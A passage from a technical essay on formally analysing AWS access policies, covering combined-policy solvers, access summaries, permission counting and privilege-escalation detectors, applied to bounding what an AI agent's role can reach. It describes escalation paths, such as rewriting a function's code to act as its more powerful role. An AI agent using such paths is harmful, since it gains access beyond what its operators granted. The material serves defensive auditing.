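Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to handle both problems. It uses Zelkova to translate each policy, then joins the formulas according to AWS's rules. For the role Ace in account 111 and the bucket in account 222, it includes the bucket policy twice, first with Ace as the principal and then with the account. Without explicit denials, the result is:

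```
Ace_policy(p = 111/Ace, a, r)
AND ( bucket_policy(p = 111/Ace, a, r)
      OR bucket_policy(p = 111, a, r) )
```

Every part of the formula uses the same *a* and *r*, so all parts describe one action on one resource. If the bucket policy admits account 111, its first version is false because `111/Ace` and `111` are different strings, but its second version is true for reads. The whole formula is then true for exactly the reads that Ace's own policy allows.

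For one known request, the formula gives the same answer as the simplified algorithm in Barnett and colleagues' paper. The formula can also leave the action and resource open, so a solver can search for any request that Ace could make. The full model adds steps for temporary sessions, which hosted agents normally use, because permissions can pass from the account to the role and from the role to the session.

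### Testing the model

A proof about this formula is useful only if the formula matches what AWS does. In Barnett and colleagues' roughly 1,500 tests, the model always agreed with AWS's production engine. The tests varied each policy's outcome but not the way the policy was written to produce it. They therefore support the rules for combining policies, while the evidence for the translation of wildcards and conditions comes from earlier testing of Zelkova.

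The tests exposed two gaps in AWS's documentation. One involves how permissions boundaries interact with `NotPrincipal`, a policy element that means "everyone except". If a bucket policy uses it to deny everyone except Ace, and Ace has a permissions boundary, Ace is denied too. AWS now warns that a denial using `NotPrincipal` always blocks a user or role with a boundary, even one listed as an exception. It recommends using a condition on the caller's name instead.

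A likely reason is that AWS evaluates the boundary through a hidden stand-in for the caller. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this stand-in as a "virtual boundary principal" that no policy can name directly. A policy therefore can't list it as an exception. An evaluator that lacks this rule would overstate the agent's access.

AWS has also applied proof to the engine that makes authorization decisions. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, AWS spent four years rebuilding the engine in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and deployed the new version in 2024. The new engine behaves the same as the old one and handles a billion calls a second. The use of proof makes it less likely that a change to the engine will alter decisions by accident. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer is a separate model, so it still needs its own tests.

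Analysing several policies together takes little extra time. On one million requests from AWS services, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer had a median response time of 182 milliseconds and answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. Barnett and colleagues also compared it with an internal security tool that merged policies for Zelkova in its own way. On 3,819 requests, the results were identical and the new model was about 100 milliseconds slower on average. The security team switched to the new model because the tests had assured it that the model follows AWS's rules and the speed was similar. The switch also let the team include more types of policy in its checks, such as resource-based policies.

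Another internal tool at Amazon uses the model before anyone changes a service control policy. It checks that the change will not open access that should stay closed or block permissions that applications need. In 2025 the model itself was available only inside AWS, although AWS was building products on it for customers.

### The case against formal proofs

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik had worked on a simplified version of Zelkova for people who could not use AWS's own, and still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, but with caution about how much the proofs are worth to them.

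Some evidence suggests that a solver is often unnecessary. The specialised solver for regular expressions finished first in only 525 of two million checks, which suggests that few policies contain difficult patterns. A much simpler program could compare most of the other policies. Stedi's unexpected role had a plain wildcard in its permissions, so a careful reader could have found it without a solver.

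It is hard to tell from a policy's appearance whether it is one of the easy ones. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* gives an example of a bucket policy that seems very strict but makes the bucket public. The caller must be a user named Alice, carry a finance department label, belong to some AWS organisation, use two-factor authentication, connect securely and call from one particular private address. Any outsider can meet these conditions by creating a user named Alice in their own account, adding the label and setting up everything else.

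A second policy in the same article allows everyone to read the bucket but then denies everyone outside one named organisation, so it isn't public. A simple checker that looks for unconditional allow statements open to everyone would wrongly flag this policy, and would wrongly pass the Alice policy because it has conditions.

A solver works from the meaning of the whole policy, so it can find a mistake that nobody has listed. Adding rules to the simple checker would let it catch more mistakes, including `ForAllValues`, but someone would have to know about each mistake first, and the rules would also have to account for how statements interact. Since most solver checks take a fraction of a second, it seems sensible to use one on any policy with conditions or overlapping denials. For a short policy without either, careful reading may be enough.

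Kaushik also argued that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad rules difficult to write. This criticism is harder to answer, because a proof is only as good as the rule the solver is asked to check. In the Alice example, the solver can reach the right answer only because people at AWS decided which conditions are good evidence that a caller is trusted. They also had to decide how many network addresses a policy can admit before it counts as public. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, Zelkova uses a fixed threshold for this.

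A spelling mistake can make a proof worthless. Suppose an analyst of the invented account asks whether the agent can access `sale-payroll`, leaving out an *s*. The solver will correctly find no such access, because the agent's policy allows access only to buckets whose names begin with `sales-`. But this result doesn't show whether the agent can access the real bucket, `sales-payroll`. To guard against such mistakes, the analyst can check that the rule is able to fail by removing the payroll denial from a copy of the policy and running the search again. If the solver still finds nothing, the rule is not testing the real bucket.

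### The invented account as a formula

In the invented account, the agent acts as `report-agent`, and two policies affect its own requests. With the principal fixed, the formulas need only *a* for the action and *r* for the resource:

```
role = ( ((a = read OR a = write) AND r matches sales-*/*)
         OR ((a = update OR a = invoke) AND r = report-export) )
       AND NOT (r matches sales-payroll/*)

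org  = NOT ( (a = write OR a = delete) AND r matches sales-archive/* )

E    = role AND org
```

*E* is true for exactly the requests that the agent can make successfully as itself. The task needs to read from `sales-orders` and write to `sales-reports`, so the intended use, *I*, becomes a bounding policy with two allow statements:

```
I = (a = read AND r matches sales-orders/*)
    OR (a = write AND r matches sales-reports/*)
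```

A solver can now settle several statements about the account. For each one, it searches for a request that would prove the statement false.

| Statement | The solver searches for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot access payroll objects as itself | a request in *E* to `sales-payroll` | none, so proved |
| The agent cannot write or delete in the archive as itself | a write or delete in *E* to `sales-archive` | none, so proved |
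| The agent can do everything the task needs | a request in *I* but not in *E* | none, so proved |
| The agent can do nothing beyond the task | a request in *E* but not in *I* | found, so false |

The first result covers every possible object name. If the denial covered only names ending in `.csv`, the same search would find a request such as reading `sales-payroll/march.xlsx`. The proof applies only to requests that the agent makes as `report-agent`. Requests that `report-export` makes as `export-role` need a separate formula.

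For the last statement, the solver might return this counterexample:

```
a = write
r = sales-orders/order-1.csv
```

AWS allows this request, as the earlier request-by-request check found, but the intended use includes only reading from `sales-orders`. The agent can therefore overwrite the orders it is supposed to report on.

A solver may return any counterexample, so the analyst cannot rely on getting this one. To look only for unwanted writes, the analyst can do as the university administrator did and set a bound that allows every action other than writing, plus writes to `sales-reports`. Any counterexample must then be a write to somewhere else.

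Customers can make similar comparisons through AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the analyzer compares a new policy with a reference policy and returns PASS or FAIL. Comparing only the role's policy with *I* would also return FAIL, but partly because the role's policy allows writing to `sales-archive`, which only the organisation policy prevents. To avoid such false alarms, the analyst has to compare the combined formula *E* with *I*.

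One counterexample shows that the agent has too much access, but not how much. Asking for another might produce a write to `sales-orders/order-2.csv`, and the solver could go on inventing file names forever. It is better to add the whole category "write to `sales-orders`" to the bound and search again. Repeating this until the search fails produces six categories of access beyond the task:

- writing to `sales-orders`
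- reading from `sales-reports`
- reading from `sales-archive`
- updating `report-export`
- invoking `report-export`
- reading or writing in any other bucket whose name begins with `sales-`, apart from `sales-payroll`

No bucket in the account currently falls into the last category, but if someone creates one named `sales-forecast` tomorrow, the agent will be able to read and overwrite its contents even if the policies don't change.

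## Listing what is reachable and measuring its size

The analyst in the last section found six categories of unwanted access by hand, through repeated solver searches. AWS automated this kind of work in IAM Access Analyzer, launched in December 2019 to list who has access to a customer's resources. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) describes the method behind it.

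Customers used to have to know what to ask Zelkova and how to write it as a rule. Backes and colleagues replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Customers no longer write a rule, so they can't make a mistake in writing it, but someone still has to read the list of who has access and judge each entry.

### From nine combinations to three findings

Their example is a policy with conditions on two fields, the private network a request comes from and the AWS organisation that makes it:

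```
allow  if network is vpc-a or vpc-b
allow  if organisation is o-2
deny   if network is vpc-b and organisation is not o-1
```

Nobody could list every request that a real policy allows. There are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in the newer internet address format, IPv6. But this policy names only two networks and two organisations, and it treats all other networks alike and all other organisations alike. Each field therefore has three cases, which makes nine combinations. A program can ask Zelkova about each one:

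| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **vpc-a** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **vpc-b** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

The program could correctly print the five allowed combinations as five findings, but the list would be longer than necessary because the first row amounts to "anyone on vpc-a". This approach would also be slow for bigger policies, since six fields with five cases each give 15,625 combinations.

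Stratified abstraction starts with the broadest description and splits it only when it has to. For each description, it asks the solver whether the policy allows some request that fits this description but none of the narrower ones below it. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the program tightens one field at a time and tries the results, leaving out any that already fall inside a finding. On the example it proceeds like this:

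1. It tries "any network, any organisation". The only requests outside the narrower descriptions come from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation, and the policy denies those. The program splits the description into four: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2, each with the other field left open.
2. It tries "vpc-a, any organisation". The policy allows vpc-a even with an unnamed organisation, so this is a finding.
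3. It tries "any network, o-2". The policy allows o-2 from an unnamed network, so this is a finding too.
4. It tries "vpc-b, any organisation" and "any network, o-1". Both fail, because the policy denies vpc-b with an unnamed organisation and o-1 from an unnamed network. The program splits them again.
5. Only one of the resulting descriptions is not already inside a finding, namely vpc-b with o-1. The policy allows it, so it becomes the third finding.

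The program makes six queries instead of nine and reports three alternatives: the network is vpc-a, the organisation is o-2, or the network is vpc-b and the organisation is o-1.

### Sound, precise and compact

Backes and colleagues set three requirements for such a list and prove that their algorithm meets them. Let *P* be the set of requests the policy allows, and *F*₁ to *F*ₙ the sets of requests that the findings describe.

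- The list is sound if *P* ⊆ *F*₁ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ, so that every allowed request falls under some finding. A reader who is happy with each finding can then be happy with the whole policy.
- It is precise if each finding contains an allowed request that no narrower available description contains. "Everybody has access" is a sound summary of any policy, but it is precise only if the policy really is that open.
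- It is compact if removing any finding would leave out some of the requests that the list describes.

A precise finding can still include requests that the policy denies. For example, the finding "organisation is o-2" includes requests from o-2 on vpc-b. This error is safe when calculating reach because it overstates access, but it also means the list can omit a denial that is in effect.

Precision also depends on which descriptions the program can use. It takes them from the values named in the policy, and any two descriptions of the same field must either be nested or not overlap at all. The patterns `sales-*` and `*-archive` break this rule because both match `sales-archive`, but each also matches names the other doesn't. An analyst would first have to split such patterns into pieces that don't overlap.

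To test the method, Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings, excluding the other 88% as too simple. The program took under 430 milliseconds per finding on every policy except one, which took 2,267. For 64% of these 165 policies, it produced at most a fifth of the possible number of findings. It queried the solver for 22% of the possible findings on the median policy, and for all of them on 15% of policies.

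These figures show that the method is fast and compresses policies a good deal relative to its own search space. The evaluation didn't test whether administrators understand the lists.

### What IAM Access Analyzer reports now

The service has grown since 2019 and now produces three kinds of findings, described in AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. For external findings, the customer chooses one account or a whole organisation as the "zone of trust", and the service treats every principal inside it as trusted.

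| Findings | Start from | What they list | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| External access | Each supported resource | Principals outside the zone of trust that its policy admits | None |
| Internal access | Resources the customer selects | Users and roles inside the account or organisation that can reach them | Per resource monitored |
| Unused access | Each user and role | Roles, keys, passwords and permissions that nobody has used in a chosen period | Per user or role |

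AWS added internal findings to IAM Access Analyzer in June 2025, at first covering only S3 buckets, tables in the DynamoDB database service, and saved copies (snapshots) of Relational Database Service databases. The analysis combines identity-based and resource-based policies, service control policies, resource control policies and permissions boundaries, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

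The AWS documentation page *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* contradicts this, stating that both kinds of analyzer read only resource-based policies. That statement is probably left over from when external findings were the only kind. The AWS launch announcement also lists identity policies, and an internal analysis without them would miss most of the access that roles have.

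Access Analyzer can also examine a policy before anyone attaches it. AWS offers basic checks on the policy itself, the custom comparisons that return PASS or FAIL, and a generator that drafts a policy from logged activity.

Findings can be out of date. External findings may take up to 30 minutes to change after someone edits a resource's policy. An edit to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new scan, so its effect appears only at the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. Internal analysis runs daily. If an agent starts ten minutes after an administrator widens a bucket's policy, it may have access that no finding shows yet. An administrator can request a scan of a particular resource instead of waiting.

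The documentation also describes several blind spots:

- External analysis covers only resources in the Region (AWS's term for a geographic area with its own data centres) where the customer has switched it on. A company that uses four Regions needs four external analyzers.
- It considers only some condition keys, mainly those that outsiders cannot directly influence. When it can't tell whether a statement admits an outsider, it reports a finding anyway.
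- It ignores the state of outside accounts. A finding that account 222 can read a bucket appears even if nobody in account 222 has permission to use that access.
- It does not report access by AWS's own services, which matters if an agent can get one of those services to act for it.
- Internal findings are unavailable to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

AWS does not mention session policies or endpoint policies among those that internal analysis evaluates, so the reported access may be too large.

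### Starting from the credential instead

External and internal findings both start from a resource and list who can reach it. That suits a security team guarding a payroll bucket, but an agent's operator starts with a credential and needs a list of what it can reach. Unused-access findings start from an identity, but they list only the services and actions that identity hasn't used, not individual buckets.

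One way to list what an agent can reach is to have an internal analyzer monitor every supported resource, download the findings and keep those that name the agent's role. A customer can select all resources of a type in an account, and the analyzer then includes new ones automatically. But AWS charges monthly for each monitored resource, so the bill grows with the number of resources in the account, even if there is only one agent. The findings also leave out resources that the customer didn't select or whose type internal analysis doesn't support, and the agent may be able to reach some of those.

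The operator can also check one resource at a time. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, an internal AWS model built by Barnett and colleagues, can determine whether a principal has any access to a bucket under all the policies involved. At its median response time of 182 milliseconds, checking one role against 10,000 buckets, one after another, would take about half an hour. Doing the same for all 500 roles in an account would require five million checks and take more than ten days. Customers who cannot use AWS's internal model can run the same kind of check with Cloud Copilot's iam-lens.

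The larger task is building the inventory, a complete list of resources and their policies. The operator needs this first because nobody can check a bucket that is missing from the list.

In the agent's own account, the operator has to read the resources' policies as well as the role's, because a bucket's policy can grant access on its own. For resources in other accounts, the role's own policies must also allow the request, so they set an upper limit on what the role can reach, even if the operator can't read any policies in those accounts. The exception is anything open to the public, which the agent can request without using its credential.

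A third approach fixes the principal in the combined formula and runs stratified abstraction on the action and the resource. The algorithm works with any fields, so it can summarise what one role can do as well as who can use one bucket. It produces patterns such as "read from `sales-*`", which also cover buckets that don't exist yet. The formula still has to include the resource-based policies.

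### Counting the requests a policy allows

A short list of findings can describe a very large reach, since a single finding can cover read access to everything. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures a policy by the number of different requests it allows. Its tool, Quacky, translates the policy into a formula, much as Zelkova does, and passes it to a model counter, a program that works out how many solutions a formula has.

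Quacky's counter turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that a string passes through one character at a time. Each allowed string is a path that ends in an accepting state. Given a maximum string length, the program can count these paths without following each one.

An ordinary solver becomes too slow for counting allowed requests as their number grows. Eiers and colleagues had Z3 find solutions one at a time, excluding those it had already found. The test policy allowed two actions on the names `foo*` and `bar`. When the asterisk could stand for at most one character, the policy allowed 516 requests, and Z3 found them all in 17 seconds. With two characters, it allowed about 130,000, and Z3 found only 3,446 within the 20-minute time limit. Quacky finished in under a second.

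One paper applies the measure to the theft of data from the bank Capital One, in which an outsider gained use of a role with broad access to S3 buckets. The real policy is confidential, so the paper compares a simplified version with two narrower ones. Names may be up to 20 characters long, using a set of 66 characters.

| The policy allows reading | Possible names, approximately |
|---|---|
| Every object | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |
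| Every object in the bucket `firewall` | 1.05 × 10²⁰ |
| Two named objects | 2 |

The second figure is easy to check. The prefix `firewall/` takes up nine characters and leaves eleven free, and 66¹¹ is about 10²⁰.

Counting is most useful when the answer should be small. A user on an AWS forum wanted to restrict a bucket to a few identities, and the suggested policy included one identifier ending in a wildcard. Quacky counted 84 billion possible identifiers of up to 20 characters. Without the wildcard entry, it counted two, which an administrator can compare with the number of people who should have access.

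Large counts are harder to interpret. In December 2021, AWS changed the policy of a role that its support systems use and accidentally included permission to read customers' S3 objects. Several users noticed and objected, and AWS removed the permission. With names of up to 100 characters, Quacky gives these counts for simplified versions:

| Version | Actions | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
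| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the fix | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues write that the ability to read objects raised permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their own figures show an increase of only a quarter. The fixed policy still allows about 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, although neither version lets the role read a customer's files. So the count rose far less for the one change that alarmed people, the ability to read objects, than for the changes that didn't.

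*Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the tool that also handles Google Cloud. The tool counts about twice as many allowed requests for a role that views stored objects as for a role that creates them, and each role allows requests the other does not. These counts don't measure whether it is worse for an agent to read the wrong file or to write one, which depends on the file.

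Quacky remains the usual reference for this kind of measurement. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites Zelkova for comparing policies and Quacky for counting what they allow.

### Possible requests and existing resources

Quacky normally counts every name that someone could give a resource, so the count depends on the length limit and on how many characters the bucket's name uses. With a limit of 20 characters, `sales-orders/` leaves seven for the object name and `sales-archive/` leaves six. The orders bucket therefore has 66 times as many possible object names as the archive, although it holds 90,000 objects and the archive holds 480,000.

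Eiers and colleagues point out that a user who knows which resources exist can add them to the formula as a constraint, so that Quacky counts only requests to those resources. This count is usually more useful to an agent's operator because it measures how much there is to read or overwrite today. Adding a file can make the count out of date but doesn't affect the pattern in a finding, so it makes sense to keep both.

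Network addresses are an exception because the older IPv4 format has only 2³² of them, so a count of possible addresses is already meaningful. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, AWS's check for public S3 buckets treats a policy as public if it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses (about 16.8 million), excluding statements that name a trusted party, such as a particular account. That threshold is the size of the largest address block that a single company owns. The count is "projective", meaning that an address counts once if any request from it would succeed, whatever the user or action.

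For example, a policy might contain these three statements:

```
allow  user Alice  from 14.0.0.0/7
allow  user Bob    from 20.0.0.0/7
deny   everyone    from 14.0.0.0/8
```

The ranges divide the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike, so it is enough to test one address from each group:

| Group | Addresses | Does any request succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | no |
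| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | yes, from Bob |

No request succeeds from any other address. The total is 50,331,648 addresses, which is over the limit, so the policy is public. Zelkova combines the tests and the addition into a single formula that ordinary solvers can handle. AWS tried this on 700,000 policies with a three-second timeout for each, and only 13 timed out. A second version, which avoids arithmetic so that one more solver can be used, reduced the number of timeouts to seven.

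AWS could not use Quacky's counter here because the counter doesn't support bit vectors, which Zelkova uses to represent addresses. The AWS researchers also object that Quacky takes more than 100 seconds on average for policies on virtual machines. That figure matches Quacky's times without its main optimisation. With the optimisation, the average in the same tests was about 10 seconds, which is still too slow for a three-second limit.

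### Using counts to check a summary

Counting can also measure how far a readable summary departs from the policy. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents a tool that describes the resources a policy allows, which is what an agent's operator needs. The tool derives an exact pattern from the automaton, then uses a language model to simplify it. In one example, the exact pattern is more than 4,000 characters long, and the simplified one is `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`.

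A model counter then divides the number of names that match both the simplified and the exact pattern by the number that match at least one. A score of 1 means that both patterns match the same names up to the length limit. If the score is below the user's threshold, the tool returns the exact pattern instead. On 546 AWS policies, the simplified pattern scored 1 in 497 cases and had almost nothing in common with the exact one in 27. Processing took about six seconds per policy.

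In a user study, the tool raised participants' accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%, which is good evidence that readable summaries help people. But for an agent's reach, the threshold should be 1, because a summary that scores 0.99 may leave out a whole bucket if the bucket accounts for few of the possible names. The output also covers only resources, so an operator would have to run the tool separately for reading and for writing.

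### What `report-agent` can reach as itself

Stratified abstraction gives four findings for the invented account if the principal is fixed as `report-agent` and the descriptions come from the two policies:

- read from any bucket named `sales-*`
- write to any bucket named `sales-*`
- update `report-export`
- invoke `report-export`

The list is sound, but it omits both denials and so suggests that the agent can read the payroll data and overwrite the archive. The broad description becomes a finding because the agent could read a bucket called `sales-forecast` if one existed, and no narrower description covers that request. But the broad description also covers `sales-payroll`.

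The analyst solves this by adding the inventory's four bucket names to the available descriptions, along with a constraint that the resource must be in one of these buckets or be the function. Every request to a `sales-*` bucket now fits one of the narrower descriptions, so the program has to split the first two findings by bucket. It drops the combinations that the policies deny.

| Finding | Existing resources |
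|---|---|
| Read from `sales-orders` | 90,000 objects |
| Read from `sales-reports` | 12,000 objects |
| Read from `sales-archive` | 480,000 objects |
| Write to `sales-orders` | 90,000 objects |
| Write to `sales-reports` | 12,000 objects |
| Update `report-export` | 1 function |
| Invoke `report-export` | 1 function |

All seven findings are exact. Using its own identity, the agent can read 582,000 of the account's 585,000 objects, overwrite 102,000 and delete none. The broader findings are still worth keeping because they also cover buckets created later.

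An external analyzer would report nothing about these buckets because none of them has a policy. An internal analyzer monitoring all four would list `report-agent` for three of them. With the resource types available at launch, it would not report the agent's access to the `report-export` function. The function adds only one to a count of resources, but the agent can update it to choose the code that runs as `export-role`.

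## Following access gained through other identities

When the agent replaces the code of `report-export`, AWS checks only whether `report-agent` may update the function. When the new code requests a file from S3, AWS checks the policies that apply to `export-role`, and these allow some requests that the agent cannot make as `report-agent`.

An escalation path is a sequence of permitted steps by which a principal gains permissions it did not start with. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for mapping these paths, describes a typical one from the company's security work. A user with few permissions can update a function, the function's role can run commands on a virtual machine, and from there the path leads into another account.

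### Five ways to gain permissions

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, present a program that detects escalation paths. For the 2026 version of the paper, they reviewed more than 14,000 operations that AWS supports and sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five categories:

| Category | How a principal gains permissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks the access control system to grant an identity more permissions | Attaching a wider policy to itself |
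| Permission delegation | It gets another entity to make that request | Having a deployment service change a function's role |
| Permission inheritance | It forms a link with an entity that already has the permissions | Adding a user to a group |
| Code execution | It runs code as another identity | Updating a function's code |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another identity's credentials | Creating an access key for another user |

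Taking on a role fits the definition of inheritance, because the principal gets whatever permissions the role has.

Which restrictions still apply depends on how the principal gained its access. If it runs code as another identity or uses that identity's credentials, that identity's policies govern its requests, and the denials in the principal's own policies no longer apply. If it attaches a wider policy to itself, its permissions boundary and explicit denials still apply to every request unless it changes or removes them.

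SpecterOps gives an example in which a permissions boundary blocks a path. A deployment role's policy allows it to create functions and to "pass" roles to them, which means choosing the role a function runs as. The policy alone would let it create a function that runs as an administrator. Its boundary allows creating and updating functions but doesn't include passing roles, so AWS denies that step. The boundary still allows updates to existing functions. If one of them already runs as a powerful role, the deployment role may be able to use that role by changing the function.

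### The permission flow graph

In all five categories, permissions pass from one entity to another. Hu and Khurshid call this a permission flow. An entity here is a user, group, role or service, and their program represents an account as a graph with four parts:

- *E* is the set of entities.
- *F* is the set of possible flows, each a pair (*e*₁, *e*₂) meaning that *e*₂ could receive the permissions of *e*₁.
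- *A*(*e*) is the set of permissions that entity *e* has.
- *W*(*e*₁, *e*₂) is true if that flow is currently enabled.

Hu and Khurshid wrote 219 templates by hand to find the possible flows. Each template gives a source type, a destination type and the operations that can enable a flow between them. In one template, for example, the operation that adds a user to a group enables a flow from the group to the user. Delegation accounts for 149 templates, code execution for 42, permission requests for 15, credential takeover for 7 and inheritance for 6. The program ignores permissions that cannot enable a flow, except the target permission, whose reachability the analyst wants to check.

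The program then updates every entity's permissions by this formula:

*A*′(*e*₂) = *A*(*e*₂) ∪ ⋃ { *A*(*e*₁) : (*e*₁, *e*₂) ∈ *F* and *W*(*e*₁, *e*₂) = true }

The program adds to each entity's own permissions those of every entity with an enabled flow to it. It repeats this update until nothing changes, a state called a fixed point. It then checks whether the starting principal has gained a permission that can enable another flow. If so, it enables that flow and propagates permissions again.

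Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the Capital One theft. A virtual machine runs as Role 2, which can take on Role 1, which can read the data. Leaving out the parts that don't affect this path, the permissions develop as follows:

| Stage | Virtual machine | Role 2 | Role 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | take on Role 1 | read the data |
| After the first propagation | take on Role 1 | take on Role 1 | read the data |
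| After the machine takes on Role 1 | take on Role 1, read the data | take on Role 1 | read the data |

The procedure never removes a permission or disables a flow, so it must stop. With *n* entities and *p* relevant permissions, it can grant a new permission to an entity at most *np* times and enable at most *n*² flows. Every round except the last does at least one of these, so there are at most *np* + *n*² + 1 rounds. Each round examines every flow, so the total time is polynomial.

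The order of steps doesn't matter either, because using one permission never removes another. The program can therefore use each permission as soon as it appears instead of trying different sequences. On a real configuration with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, it finished within 40 seconds.

In real AWS accounts, a principal can lose permissions as well as gain them. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, point out that a policy can contain both allow and deny statements, so attaching it may give a principal one permission and remove another. A principal may therefore have to lose access at one step to gain more later.

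Hu and Khurshid's graph has no denials or conditions. Ignoring a denial can overstate the reach but not understate it. An analyst can reduce the error by calculating each identity's effective permissions before building the graph, but the formula still adds permissions to an entity without checking whether that entity's own boundary or denials would block them.

### Why the general problem has no algorithm

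Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a much more general version of the question. They describe a system as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks the matrix for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

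A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system.

Their proof shows that a protection system can simulate any Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, and the rights each subject has to itself record the symbol in that position and the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system.

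If commands cannot create anything, the number of possible matrices is finite, so a program can decide safety. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as is the general problem of analysing policies with wildcards. Harrison and colleagues note that every real system limits how many objects it can create, which makes safety decidable, though still difficult to decide.

Some systems that allow unlimited creation are still easy to analyse. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* recounts that, in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes the rules of this kind of system. If Alice has the "take" right to Bob, she can copy any right he has. If she has the "grant" right to Bob, she can give him any right she has.

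Two subjects who cooperate can share the same rights whichever way a take or grant right between them points. A group of subjects linked this way forms what Bishop calls an island, and each member can get any right that another member has. To decide whether a subject could obtain a right, a program can look for a suitable chain of islands without trying sequences of commands.

The cooperative test assumes that everyone helps. Bishop also gives a linear-time test for theft, in which nobody who already has the right grants it to anyone. For an agent, the cooperative test is more cautious because it covers cases where another program passes on access by mistake.

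Bishop reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that safety can be undecidable even in growth-only systems, where no command deletes anything, if commands can test for two rights at once. Safety in these systems is decidable if each command tests for only one right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, also found an error in the 1976 paper that came from wrongly assuming that one restricted class of systems was growth-only.

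The polynomial limit on Hu and Khurshid's procedure therefore depends on the list of entities being fixed and on permissions only being added. AWS looks more like the difficult systems because principals can create new roles, and many escalations need two permissions together, such as updating a function and invoking it. Programs that analyse AWS get an answer by simplifying the problem, for example by ignoring lost permissions or stopping after a set number of steps. The 1976 result rules out a single method that always works, but not a proof for a particular account.

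### How many paths the detectors miss

Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three free tools. PMapper, from the security company NCC Group, builds a graph of how users and roles can act as one another. Pacu, from Rhino Security Labs, and Cloudsplaining, from Salesforce, check for known patterns of risky permissions. Each of the 533 test tasks consisted of an account configuration, an untrusted entity and a target permission that the entity could reach by escalation.

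| Share of paths missed | 500 synthetic tasks | 31 public tasks | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

TAC's wider coverage is plausible, since Pacu has only 21 patterns and TAC has 219 templates that it can combine into longer paths. But the 0% depends on how well people read the documentation for 14,000 operations. If they overlooked an operation that passes on permissions, or AWS adds one later, TAC will miss every path that needs it. The tests used 206 of the 219 templates, so they can't show how many templates TAC lacks.

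The synthetic tasks are a weak check on this. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the accounts and their escalations from AWS documentation and published descriptions of known techniques. People then checked every step of every path, so the paths are probably real, but they are unlikely to include an escalation that nobody has documented. The generated accounts have 137 entities on average, which makes them much closer to real accounts than the public tasks, which have two or three.

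Hu and Khurshid argue that success on three independent sets of tasks shows that the good results don't depend on one source. However, the sets are not fully independent, because the language model drew on all 31 public tasks when it wrote the synthetic ones.

The real configurations are independent, but there are only two, both from one cloud security startup. A detector that misses half of such paths would still have a one in four chance of finding both.

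The reason PMapper missed the paths it did is also unclear. Hu and Khurshid say it does not cover delegation, code execution or credential takeover. But according to NCC Group, if a user cannot read a file, PMapper checks whether the user could start a virtual machine that can. The three categories also account for 198 of the 219 templates, yet PMapper missed only 12% of the synthetic tasks. Either PMapper covers more than Hu and Khurshid say, or few of the synthetic tasks depend on those categories.

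The comparison gives little information about false alarms. Hu and Khurshid give all the tools perfect precision because each one reports a path only when it can list the steps. But every task contains a real escalation, so the comparison did not test the tools on an account without one. On a real account, TAC could report a path that a denial blocks.

### When the auditor sees only part of the account

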